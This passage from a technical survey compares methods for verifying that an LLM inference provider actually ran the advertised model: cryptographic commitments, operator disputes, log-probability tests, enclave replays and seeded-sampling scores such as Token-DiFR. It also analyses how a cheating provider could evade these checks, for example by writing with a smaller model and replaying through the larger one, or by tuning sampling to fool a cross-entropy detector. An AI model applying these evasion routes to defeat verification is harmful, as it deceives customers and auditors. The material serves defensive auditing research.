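Suppose a layer contains errors. The verifier selects this layer with probability p and samples m of its entries, of which a share ρ is off by more than ε_tol. The chance of accepting the answer is then at most

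1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ],

plus a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. With p = 0.5, ρ = 1% and m = 100, the bound is 68%, so one such audit may catch the cheater only about a third of the time. Errors smaller than ε_tol don't count at all, however many there are.

The verifier prioritizes layers where changes affect the output most, which it estimates from the statistics of the weight matrices. A cheating provider who knew this rule could alter the other layers without being caught, so Baser and colleagues also select some layers at random, which gives every layer some chance of being checked.

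On the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the commitment and proofs took the provider 98.6 milliseconds, about 1% of the inference time. Verification took 12 milliseconds without a GPU. The detection rate was 96.0%, and between 94.9% and 96.3% on three newer models. The same caution applies to these figures as to the TOPLOC results from the same paper. The scheme also depends on a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge openings.

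*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* combines commitments with checks, along paths through the network, that each neuron's activation follows from those of its parent neurons. The approach relies on the fact that if two models' output distributions differ enough, their activations must also differ at some layer. A verifier that samples only a few places can still miss that layer.

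### TAO narrows a dispute to one operator

In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), an answer stands unless somebody challenges it. The provider publishes a hash covering the model, the input, the output and details of its setup. If nobody challenges the answer within a fixed period, the provider gets paid. A challenger runs the model on its own hardware and can open a dispute if the results differ by more than a calibrated threshold.

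The two sides then search for the first operator that went wrong, where an operator is a single step such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. The provider divides the model's sequence of operators into slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes the slices and picks the first one whose output differs from the provider's by more than the threshold, thereby accepting that slice's inputs. They repeat this within the chosen slice until one operator remains. With two slices per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds for models with 1,000 to 5,000 operators. During the dispute, the challenger did as much computation as 0.39 to 1.24 ordinary passes through the model.

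The final operator has a mathematical error bound. For a sum s of n numbers xᵢ, the computed value ŝ satisfies

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, so a sum of 4,096 numbers has γ ≈ 0.00024. This worst case requires all the rounding errors to push in the same direction. If they are independent and average zero, about 4u√(n − 1), or 0.000015, is enough with 99.93% confidence.

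Yao and colleagues measured how much results differ between GPUs by running 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU. They tripled the largest differences for each operator to set thresholds. For transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. If a result falls within the theoretical bound, a committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the result also meets the stricter measured thresholds.

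Yao and colleagues also simulated an attacker that altered intermediate values to change the next token while staying within the limits. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded in up to 12.6% of cases under the worst-case bound, up to 2.4% under the probabilistic bound, and never under the measured thresholds. The 1,000 honest runs per model produced no false disputes, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 0.3%.

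These tests used 32-bit arithmetic with settings that reduce nondeterminism. A single rounding in bf16 can have a relative error 65,536 times as large as one in 32-bit arithmetic, so checking a provider that serves in bf16 would require new, looser thresholds. A cheater could then deviate further from the claimed model without being detected.

### Small errors in every piece

TAO does not add up its error bounds across the model, which Yao and colleagues consider impractical for deep networks. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a cheater can add an undetected error of up to ε at each layer, and each layer can multiply an incoming error by up to K. After L layers, the total error can be as large as

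ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᴸ⁻¹).

With 32 layers and ε = 0.000001, this is 0.000032 for K = 1 but about 4,295 for K = 2, even though every layer passes its local check in both cases.

Lim and Yong point out in *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) that checking each layer within a tolerance does not, in general, give a guarantee for the whole network. They cite a counterexample by Or Zamir, who builds networks that compute the same function as an ordinary one but where small deviations at each layer can steer the final result. They also note that TAO has no theorem closing this gap for transformers. Their own cryptographic proofs have a related weakness, because the rules for normalization steps accept a range of values, and nobody has shown that every value in the range leads to the same tokens.

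Zamir's counterexample rules out a theorem that covers every network, but it does not show that a cheater can steer a particular public model such as Llama, whose weights the cheater did not choose. Yao and colleagues found that average differences between GPUs did not grow systematically with depth, which is encouraging. Those differences came from honest rounding, though, and a cheater can choose errors that reinforce one another. The failed attacks on the measured thresholds are better evidence, although a stronger attack might succeed.

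The problem also affects VeriLLM and TensorCommitments, because their verifiers start each local check from the provider's own intermediate values. In Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC, the verifier computes everything from the text onward, so the final discrepancy includes errors that build up across the layers. This is a strong reason to prefer a full replay when the verifier has enough compute for one.

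The results in the table are not directly comparable because the schemes were tested against different attacks, and the detection rates for SVIP, VeriLLM and TensorCommitments are listed without false positive rates.

| Method | Data sent | Verifier's work | Trust assumptions | Reported error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-DiFR | k numbers per recorded token | Full replay | Representative honest baseline; no cheap way to predict the projections | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights, from 2 tokens |
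| SVIP | 20 kilobytes per token | Small networks, 5.6 ms | Honest training; the secret stays secret | 67% of attacks detected, according to Baser and colleagues |
| VeriLLM | Hidden states between segments; commitments and sampled values | Replay of one segment per verifier | Honest majority across the whole network of verifiers | Over 99.9% of 8-bit runs detected |
| TensorCommitments | 2 bytes per token, plus openings | Recomputing sampled entries, 12 ms in total without a GPU | Trusted setup; local tolerances | 96.0% of attacks detected on Llama 2 |
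| TAO | One hash; intermediate values in a dispute | Full rerun by a challenger, then 0.39 to 1.24 passes in a dispute | A willing challenger; honest majority on the committee; local tolerances | No false disputes in 1,000 honest runs per model; no successful attacks on measured thresholds |

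## Can the top logits replace hidden states as evidence?

To record hidden states, a provider has to modify its serving software. Many services can already return something similar without changes, namely log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its leading candidates for each token. At temperature one,

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The last term is the same for every token, so the gap between two log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. A list of the top 20 therefore reveals 20 logits, up to a shared constant.

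Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, with weights from the model's output matrix. The top 20 logits work much like the random projections in Activation-DiFR, except that the directions come from the model and change from one position to the next.

Engineers use the same evidence when they move a model to new hardware. Modular, which develops software for running models, advises comparing logits against thresholds rather than expecting exact equality. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design*, for Amazon's own AI chips, also allows a third set of logits as a baseline.

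Customers can't always get this evidence. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log-probabilities per position and Anthropic returned none. A developer with a closed model has a reason to withhold log-probabilities, since they give a competitor more to train on than text alone.

### Log-probability checks in inference networks

Inference.net runs a network of up to 10,000 GPUs, from laptops to data centers, that any GPU owner can join. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes how the company checks these operators. For every generated token, the operator returns the log-probabilities of the top k candidates. After rounding and compression, this takes 25 to 31 bytes per token for k = 20, compared with about 8 for TOPLOC. The verifier then picks random positions in the answer, ten by default, and recomputes the top k at each one from the text before it.

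At each sampled position, the verifier keeps only the tokens that appear in both lists. It pools the operator's log-probabilities from all these positions into one set and its own into another, then compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 50% of the operator's values lie below −3 but only 46% of the verifier's do, the gap at −3 is 4 percentage points. The test converts D and the number of values into a p-value, and the verifier accepts the operator if the p-value is at least 0.95.

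That is an unusual way to use a p-value, because two independent samples from the same distribution would reach 0.95 only about 5% of the time. Honest operators pass because their values are not independent of the verifier's. Both machines score the same tokens in the same context, so the two sets of values are nearly identical, D is close to zero and the p-value is close to 1. The 0.95 limit is a practical cut-off and does not correspond to any known false positive rate.

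Singh tested the method with 10,000 prompts on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the top 10 tokens at 40 positions:

| Operator | p-value |
|---|---|
| Correct model on an H100 or RTX 4090 | above 0.999 |
| Same model quantized to FP8 | about 0.150 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct instead | about 0.006 |

Singh reports complete separation between honest and dishonest operators but gives no false positive rate. The margin also depends on the number of positions. If the lists overlap completely, each side has 400 values, and a p-value of 0.150 corresponds to a gap of about 8 percentage points. At the default ten positions, each side would have 100 values, and the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.90, just below the limit.

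Pooling also discards which value belongs to which token. Suppose an operator reports log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5 for two tokens, and the verifier finds −1.5 and −0.5. The two models rank the tokens in opposite order, but the pooled sets are identical, so D is zero. Singh also tracks the correlation between paired values, which would reveal the swap, but the acceptance rule uses only the p-value.

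Singh counts the verifier's work as ten single-token computations, which took 0.98 seconds. But each computation needs the cached attention values for all the preceding text, and a verifier that did not generate the answer has to compute those values first. If a sampled position is near the end, the verifier has to replay almost the whole answer. The replay also produces the hidden states at every earlier position, so the verifier could check all of them with little extra work.

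According to Singh, LOGIC catches an operator that processes the prompt with the advertised model and then generates with a cheaper one, but it does so only if the operator returns the cheaper model's own log-probabilities. TOPLOC's fingerprints cover generated tokens as well as the prompt, although Singh says it checks only the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues group the two methods together because both show only that the recorded values fit the text. Both therefore miss an operator that writes with a cheaper model and then runs the text through the advertised one to get those values.

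Another network, Ambient, uses a scheme called *Proof of Logits*. The operator hashes the full list of logits for each token, and a validator recomputes one random token and requires the same hash. To allow for different GPUs, the operator first converts the logits to a "hardware-agnostic" form. Ordinary rounding would not make the hashes match reliably, just as it could not for cryptographic hashes of hidden states. If each of 128,000 logits had a 1 in 100,000 chance of rounding differently, two honest machines would produce the same hash only 28% of the time.

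Ambient reports that verification adds less than 0.1% overhead, and it takes work credit away from operators that fail the check. It does not report error rates for the check, and its network does not yet return the proofs to customers.

### Fixing the discrete choices

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares each step separately and lets the provider do the replay, so that the provider's weights can stay secret. During generation, the server records the logits behind each discrete choice and returns a commitment to them with the answer. A discrete choice is any selection the model makes from a list, such as the next token or, in a mixture-of-experts model, the sub-networks ("experts") that process a token. If an auditor asks for a proof, the server reruns the model at higher precision, forcing it to make all the recorded choices.

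Ordinary prefill replay fixes only the tokens, so rounding can still change which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. If the replay also fixes the experts to match the original run, a small rounding error usually causes only a small change in the logits.

Imposing the choices creates a risk, because a cheating server could record whatever experts or tokens suited it. The rerun must therefore also measure how far each recorded choice is from one the reference model would have made. When the choice is a set of K items, Guo and colleagues use the smallest total change in the scores that would make those items the top K. Suppose the reference model gives four experts the scores 5.0, 4.0, 3.9 and 1.0 and has to select two. It would take the first and second:

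- If the server used the first and third, raising the third score by 0.1 would justify the choice. Rounding could explain that.
- If the server used the first and fourth, the smallest sufficient change is 3.0, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

This measure also saves storage because the server can keep only the positions of the selected items instead of a full list of logits, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models would need only about 1 kilobyte per token. In their tests, recording reduced the server's throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%.

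### The logit distance distribution

For each step, the rerun computes a distance between the server's logits and the reference model's. The main results use total variation distance. The softmax function first turns both lists of logits into probabilities, p and q, and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …).

With a vocabulary of three tokens, it could look like this:

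| Run | Token A | Token B | Token C | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| bf16 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | ½(0.01 + 0.01 + 0) = 0.01 |
| FP8 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 | ½(0.12 + 0.07 + 0.05) = 0.12 |

All three runs favor token A, so greedy decoding would give the same text. The distance of 0.12 means quantization moved 12% of the probability from token A to the other two.

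The same error in the logits can have very different effects on this distance. If two tokens have equal logits, raising one by 0.5 changes its probability from 50% to 62%, a distance of 0.12. If one token leads by 8, reducing its lead to 7.5 gives a distance of only 0.0002. At most positions one token is well ahead, so even a quantized model usually stays close to the reference. Guo and colleagues call the collected distances the logit distance distribution, and the evidence is in its tail, the few positions with large distances.

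They measured it on 500 prompts from each of three datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The server ran vLLM with two-way tensor parallelism on RTX 6000 Pro GPUs, and the reference run used 32-bit arithmetic. The table gives the share of steps above each distance:

| Advertised model | What the server ran | Above 0.1 | Above 0.2 | Above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | bf16 | 0.017% | 0.0017% | 0.00019% |
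| | FP8 | 1.7% | 0.23% | 0.054% |
| | LLaMA3-8B | 11% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | bf16 | 0.17% | 0.025% | 0.0060% |
| | FP8 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.42% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 20% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | bf16 | 0.074% | 0.0026% | 0.00047% |
| | FP8 | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.23% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | bf16 | 0.0066% | 0.00060% | 0.000085% |
| | FP8 | 1.6% | 0.19% | 0.053% |

For LLaMA3-70B, FP8 makes distances above 0.1 a hundred times as common. For Qwen3-32B, it makes them only 28 times as common, mainly because honest runs of that model already produce them ten times as often as honest runs of LLaMA3-70B. A threshold set on one model could therefore be wrong for another.

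A substituted model also leaves a different pattern from a quantized one. With the 8B substitute, more than half of the steps above 0.1 are above 0.3, while under FP8 only about 3% are. The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest runs have lighter tails than those of Qwen3-32B, which has no experts. Fixing the routing probably helps, but measuring how much would require a comparison with free routing.

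### From distances to a verdict on one request

Pooling all requests would make the best use of these differences if a provider cheated uniformly. But a provider could quantize only some requests, which would dilute the average. Guo and colleagues therefore judge each request separately, with two thresholds. The first, t₁, defines a large distance. The second, t₂, is the largest acceptable share of steps with such a distance. For an answer with T steps, the auditor computes

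p(t₁) = (number of steps with TV > t₁) / T

and flags the request if p(t₁) > t₂. With t₁ = 0.1 and t₂ = 0.02, for instance, a 200-step answer may contain up to four steps above 0.1.

To set the thresholds, the provider runs the honest model and a quantized copy on a fixed set of prompts. For each t₁, the auditor finds the largest t₂ that still catches 5% of the quantized requests, then selects the pair with the lowest estimated false positive rate. Guo and colleagues set aside 200 prompts per dataset for this step. On the rest, the auditor flagged these shares of dishonest requests:

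| Substitution | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B in FP8 | 9.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B in FP8 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B in FP8 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite in FP8 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B for 70B | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B for 32B | 96% | 96% | 97% |

The FP8 rates are low partly because the calibration requires only 5%. According to the tail table, a 200-step answer from LLaMA3-70B should average 0.034 steps with a distance above 0.1 in bf16 and 3.4 in FP8. If the steps were independent, flagging every answer with at least three such steps would catch about 66% of FP8 requests, with roughly six false alarms per million honest ones. Large distances probably cluster in certain answers, so the real figures would be worse, but a less cautious rule might still catch much more than 5%.

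Guo and colleagues tested a range of targets. Raising the target from 5% to 7% increased detection for LLaMA3-70B from 6.2% to 9.4%, while the estimated false positive rate stayed below one in a million. For Qwen3-32B, detection rose from 2.3% to 5.1%, but the estimated false positive rate rose from 4 to 60 in a million. Guo and colleagues accept low detection rates because an auditor can repeat the check on many requests. The lowest rates are also imprecise because each dataset had only 300 test prompts. A rate of 1.3% means four detected requests, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 3.4%.

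### The false positive rate and the cost of the proof

Guo and colleagues estimate that the false positive rate at the standard setting is below 1 in 100,000. They ran only thousands of honest requests, too few to measure such a low rate by counting errors, and flagged none of them. They therefore fitted a curve to the highest honest scores using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, and extended it beyond the data to estimate how often an honest request would cross the threshold.

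Counting false alarms without fitting a curve supports a much weaker claim. If an auditor flags none of 3,000 independent honest requests, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.1%, a hundred times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Confirming that estimate directly would take about 300,000 honest requests without a false alarm. The fitted curve also describes only the setup tested, which was one type of GPU and one degree of tensor parallelism, so a provider with other hardware would need a new calibration.

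Proofs are slow to produce. The prototype runs the reference model on a processor inside a TDX enclave, an Intel technology that isolates a program from the computer's owner and can attest which program ran. This took 400 times as long as GPU inference for the two dense models, 800 times for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 900 times for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At those ratios, a proof for an answer that took ten seconds to generate would take between 67 minutes and two and a half hours. Guo and colleagues consider this overhead negligible because the auditor would ask for proofs on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests. The provider doesn't have to buy GPUs with enclave support, but with this prototype the auditor still has to trust Intel's hardware.

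A cryptographic proof could in principle replace the enclave. The provider would prove only the size of the distances, so it would avoid a problem with exact integer proofs, where a provider serving in bf16 can return an honest answer that it cannot prove. But if the proof system used an integer approximation of the reference model, the approximation would add errors to those distances. The errors of an integer model like the one in Solberg's Sable could easily hide the effect of FP8.

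### A route for closed-weight models

An outsider can replay an answer only with the model's weights. This is a limit even for *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit that uses only the returned text, because the auditor must still run the advertised model locally to score it. In IMMACULATE, the provider does the replay and proves the result to the auditor:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision weights, which commits it to them without revealing them.
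2. With each answer, it returns a commitment to the recorded logits and to the random number it used for sampling.
3. The auditor sends prompts that look like ordinary traffic and asks for a proof only after the answer arrives.
4. The enclave checks the weights and records against the commitments, reruns the model, and confirms that the answer and the billed token count follow from the recorded choices. It releases the distances but not the weights.

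The provider commits before it knows which requests the auditor sent, so it can't prepare better records for only those requests. The token count matters for reasoning models, whose providers often hide the intermediate text but charge for it. Guo and colleagues prove that adding dummy steps to the bill is formally equivalent to running a different model, but did not test this kind of overcharging.

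The published hash does not show that the model is good, so a provider could commit to a small model from the start and advertise it as a large one. To rule this out, somebody has to evaluate the committed weights, perhaps by running benchmarks inside the enclave. The provider could also cheat during calibration, because the provider supplies the quantized copy. If that copy were cruder than necessary, it would be easy to detect, and the auditor would set a loose t₂ that milder quantization could pass.

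A provider might also commit to invented logits. Guo and colleagues argue that a rational provider would not gain from this, because any method that needs little compute and produces logits closer to the reference would itself be a better low-compute model, which the provider would do best to serve. But a provider could again write the answer with a small model, then replay it through the advertised model to get nearly perfect logits.

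Committing to the full logits makes this harder, because the enclave checks that the logits and the random number produce each token in the answer. The compact version, which stores only the top 20 candidates, needs a separate check on the random draw. This is because the smaller model's token will usually be among those candidates, and the list alone does not determine which one the server should have picked.

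## What does a fixed sampling seed add?

A provider can pass a check of fingerprints or log-probabilities by having a small model write the answer and using the advertised model only to process the text, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge in TOPLOC. The records prove that the advertised model can reproduce them from the text, which Karvonen and colleagues call "reconstructability", but not that it wrote the text, which they call "generation authenticity".

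If the small model generates at a tenth of the large one's cost, this trick would cut the provider's cost to 30 to 43% of the honest price. That is 10% for generation plus 20 to 33% for replay, which runs at three to five times the throughput of generation.

To close the gap, a verifier has to check how the provider chose each token. The choice depends on the logits, which the verifier can recompute, and on a random draw, which the verifier can recompute only if it knows the sampling seed.

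### Looking for unlikely tokens

A verifier without the seed can still check how probable the chosen tokens were. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe such a check in *INTELLECT-2*. They trained a 32-billion-weight reasoning model on answers generated by volunteers' GPUs, and a trusted validator replayed the answers to compare TOPLOC fingerprints. The replay also gives each token's probability under the large model.

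In honest answers, these probabilities cluster near 1 and become less common toward lower values. If a small model wrote the text, a second peak appears near 0. For example, if the large model gives a token a probability of 1% and the small model gives it 20%, the small model would pick that token 20 times as often on average. Jaghouar and colleagues describe these two distributions but give no threshold or error rate. The check should work best when the two models differ a lot, because a good small model rarely picks a token to which the large one gives a probability near 0.

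They also needed a rule against stopping early, since a worker saves computation by cutting an answer short. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-sequence token that had a probability above 10%. This rule is crude and rejects some honest answers. At a position where the token has a probability of 5%, an honest sampler stops one time in 20, and the rule rejects the answer. The rule also passes a cheater that always stops at the first position where the token has a probability of 15%. If the verifier knew the random draw, it could tell whether the answer should have ended there.

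### How the seed determines the token

Most modern serving engines, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick, which works as follows:

1. Discard the tokens that the filters exclude. Top-k filtering keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
2. For each remaining token i, draw a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and convert it to Gumbel noise, gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ).
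3. Choose the token with the largest total ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is its logit and T the temperature.

This gives every token its proper probability. Write Eᵢ for −log uᵢ, which behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1, and wᵢ for exp(ℓᵢ/T). Then

ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ = T log(wᵢ/Eᵢ),

so the largest total belongs to the token with the smallest Eᵢ/wᵢ. That quantity is the waiting time of an alarm that rings at an average rate of wᵢ. Alarm i rings first with probability wᵢ/(w₁ + w₂ + …), which is the softmax probability of token i.

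All the sampling noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone with the seed can reproduce it. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed and sampling settings, only a difference in their logits can make them choose different tokens.

### The Token-DiFR score

Karvonen and colleagues built Token-DiFR on this fact. The verifier replays the answer and, at each position, adds the seeded noise to its own logits. Let t̂ be the token with the largest total and t* the token that the provider returned. The score is the gap between their totals:

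δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]).

The provider sends nothing except the answer itself. Here is one position at temperature 1:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 0 |
| B | 4.90 | 0.28 | 5.18 | 0.02 |
| C | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 5.70 |

The verifier picks A over B by a margin of 0.02. If rounding makes the provider's logit for B 0.03 higher, B's total on the provider's machine is 5.21, so the provider returns B, which scores 0.02. An unrelated token such as C scores 285 times as much.

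The score can't be large if the logits are close. Suppose each of the provider's logits is within ε of the verifier's, and the same tokens survive the filters on both machines. The provider returned t* because its total was at least as high as t̂'s. When the verifier substitutes its own logits, each total moves by at most ε, so t̂ can lead by at most 2ε. A score of 5.70 therefore requires a difference of at least 2.85 in some logit.

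With a fixed seed, rounding should flip a token only at a near-tie. *MarginGate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in greedy decoding, where changes in the serving batch rarely flip a token, and the flips occur where the leading logits are nearly equal. Its method recomputes only the steps where the gap between those logits is small. On Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing 18.56% of the steps was enough to make whole answers repeatable.

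Filters are an exception to the 2ε limit. With top-p at 0.95, the probabilities of the 12 most likely tokens might add up to 0.9499 on the provider's machine and 0.9501 on the verifier's. The provider then keeps a thirteenth token that the verifier discards. If the provider samples that token, the verifier gives it a total of −∞, and the score is infinite. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened to four or five in every 10,000 tokens from an honest provider, so a 2,000-token answer from an honest provider would typically contain one and have an infinite mean score.

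Karvonen and colleagues therefore clip each score at a maximum:

score = min(δ, Δₘₐₓ).

The limit Δₘₐₓ is set at a high percentile of honest scores. The 99.9th percentile generally worked well for detecting quantization, which causes many small discrepancies. A higher limit at the 99.999th percentile suited rare bugs, because the evidence for them is a few large scores. Choosing the right percentile could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

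The temperature multiplies only the noise, not the logits, so scores stay comparable across temperature settings. At temperature zero there is no noise, so a verifier can compute the score without a seed.

### What happens to the small writer

Suppose the large model gives tokens A and B logits of 5.0 and 3.0, the small model gives them 4.0 and 3.8, and the seeded noise is −0.3 and 0.2. The large model's totals are 4.7 and 3.2, so it would choose A. The small model's totals are 3.7 and 4.0, so the provider returns B and scores 1.5. The provider can't lower this score by running the text through the large model afterwards or by using the correct seed, because the small model's logits are wrong.

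Karvonen and colleagues tested quantized copies, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not a smaller model substituted for the claimed one. Such a substitute should be easier to detect than a quantized copy, since its logits usually differ much more from the claimed model's.

The idea predates their paper. The sampling check in Prime Intellect's second version of TOPLOC, announced in June 2025, also relies on reproducible Gumbel noise, and the company used it when producing four million reasoning samples on 1,253 GPUs. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 penalties and calls this a false positive rate of 0.000925%. That percentage is 37 divided by four million, which assumes that every penalty was a mistake and every sample was checked. It also covers the fingerprints and the sampling check together. The run shows that the system seldom penalized anyone, but Prime Intellect gives no detection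 rate, so it is unclear how much cheating the system would have caught.

### Samplers that use one draw per token

Some software, including Hugging Face's, uses inverse-transform sampling instead. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, in vocabulary order, with each segment as long as the token's probability. It then draws one uniform random number u from the interval and returns the token whose segment contains u.

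A gap between totals makes no sense here, so Karvonen and colleagues propose a different score. They treat u as if it carried Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and calculate the probability that the noisy value lands in the returned token's stretch. If token t occupies the stretch from Cₜ₋₁ to Cₜ, the score is

log[Φ((Cₜ − u)/σ) − Φ((Cₜ₋₁ − u)/σ) + ε],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is now a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, u is 0.495 and σ is 0.01. The draw falls just inside the first token's stretch.

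| Token | Stretch | Probability with noisy u | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 69% | −0.37 |
| B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 31% | −1.18 |
| C | 0.8 to 1 | practically 0 | log ε |

An honest machine whose probability for A is 0.494 returns B, and its score drops only slightly. A provider that returns C gets the lowest possible score. The verifier has to estimate σ from honest runs and may need to rescale it when the temperature changes.

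For samplers with no convenient formula, the verifier can simulate the noise. It adds random errors to its logits, reruns the provider's sampling procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the returned token appears. Karvonen and colleagues found that this often performed nearly as well as the formulas. But the simulation can't distinguish well between rare events. A token with a true frequency of one in 10,000 will usually not appear in 1,000 trials, and neither will one with a frequency of one in a billion.

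With any sampler, the provider and the verifier also have to use the same number of random draws in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with a sampler that has no language model behind it, only four tokens with fixed probabilities. Two generators with the same seed produce the same tokens until one makes an extra draw, after which they use different random numbers for each token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions that Ollama, a program for running models locally, can skip the draw when filtering leaves only one token. A verifier that always makes the draw would then use different random numbers from Ollama for the tokens that follow.

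### Most tokens match even with the wrong seed

The simplest use of the seed is to count how often the provider and the verifier choose the same token. Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts per model at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 50. They then replayed these answers with the correct seed. Some of the answers came from the correct model with a different seed:

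| Model | Tokens matching, honest runs | Tokens matching, wrong seed | Mean Token-DiFR, honest runs | Mean Token-DiFR, wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95–100% | 85% | 0.00–0.06 | 0.27 |

They summarize the honest rate as over 98%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B matched at 97% on one A100 setup and at 95% with Hugging Face's software.

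The wrong seed still gives a high match rate because many tokens are almost certain. If the candidates at a position have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, two independent draws agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. For a token with a probability of 98% that is at least 96%, and for two equally likely tokens it is 50%. If 60% of positions were certain and the rest were even choices between two tokens, 80% of tokens would match by chance.

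A match rate of 80% or 90% therefore means little without a baseline. A 4-bit copy of Llama with the right seed matched 92% of tokens, more than the correct model did with the wrong seed. Counting matches also ignores the size of each miss, treating a near-tie between two tokens the same as an unrelated token, so Karvonen and colleagues found it a worse classifier than the gap.

### Cross-entropy needs no seed but is easier to fool

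Cross-entropy is the standard score for a verifier without the seed. For one token it is −log p(t*), where p(t*) is the probability of the returned token under the reference model. A token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6.

There is an exact relation between this score and Token-DiFR. Suppose that a provider chooses t* without regard to the verifier's noise, as it does when it uses the wrong seed. Over many draws of the noise, the verifier's largest total averages T log Σ exp(ℓᵢ/T) + γT, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the mean of the Gumbel distribution. The total for t* averages ℓ[t*] + γT. Subtracting the two gives the average unclipped score:

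T log Σ exp(ℓᵢ/T) − ℓ[t*] = −T log p(t*).

At temperature 1 this is the cross-entropy. The wrong-seed runs had measured mean cross-entropies of 0.51, 0.38 and 0.27, the same as the mean Token-DiFR scores in the table.

Honest runs and wrong-seed runs had nearly the same mean cross-entropy because both draw tokens from the right distribution, so cross-entropy can't be used to check the seed. It also includes all the randomness of ordinary sampling. For Llama, the standard deviation across tokens in honest runs was about 0.93 for cross-entropy and 0.04 for Token-DiFR. Quantizing the model to 4 bits raised the mean by a similar amount for both, about 0.05 for cross-entropy and 0.04 for Token-DiFR, but the larger variation in cross-entropy makes the change much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect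 changes such as quantization.

Cross-entropy also depends on the kind of text. A correct model has a lower cross-entropy when it lists consecutive numbers than when it lists random ones, so a threshold set on one mix of prompts may not suit another.

A provider can also manipulate the average cross-entropy, which quantization tends to raise, by making sampling slightly less random to bring it back down. Many different sets of answers have the same average, so matching the honest value does not show that the right model wrote them. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the sampling of quantized Llama this way, the cross-entropy detector fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. Token-DiFR compares each token with the choice determined by the seed, and adjusting the average does not restore those choices. The 4-bit copy's mean Token-DiFR score rose from 0.04 to 0.05 after the adjustment.

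The test may exaggerate how badly cross-entropy fails. The adjusted 4-bit copy had a mean cross-entropy of 0.46, clearly below the 0.50 to 0.51 of honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues flag only scores that are too high, so a detector that also flagged low averages might have caught this run. But a more careful provider could get closer to the honest range. The check in *INTELLECT-2* looks at the whole distribution of token probabilities, which is harder to imitate than the mean, but it also accepts any text with the right statistics.

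### Why the seed must be fixed before generation

If the provider can name the seed after producing the text, it can search for one that makes the text look right. This is easy for short answers. If we treat positions as independent, Llama's wrong-seed match rate of 76% means that a random seed has about a 6% chance of reproducing a given ten-token answer and about a one-in-a-trillion chance for 100 tokens.

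A provider that chooses its own seeds can also cheat on long answers by generating ten with the advertised model and returning the shortest, or the one that suits it best. Every token would pass the check, because the model would write that answer with that seed, but the customer would get a biased selection. A commitment sent with the answer doesn't prevent this, because the provider can choose the answer before committing.

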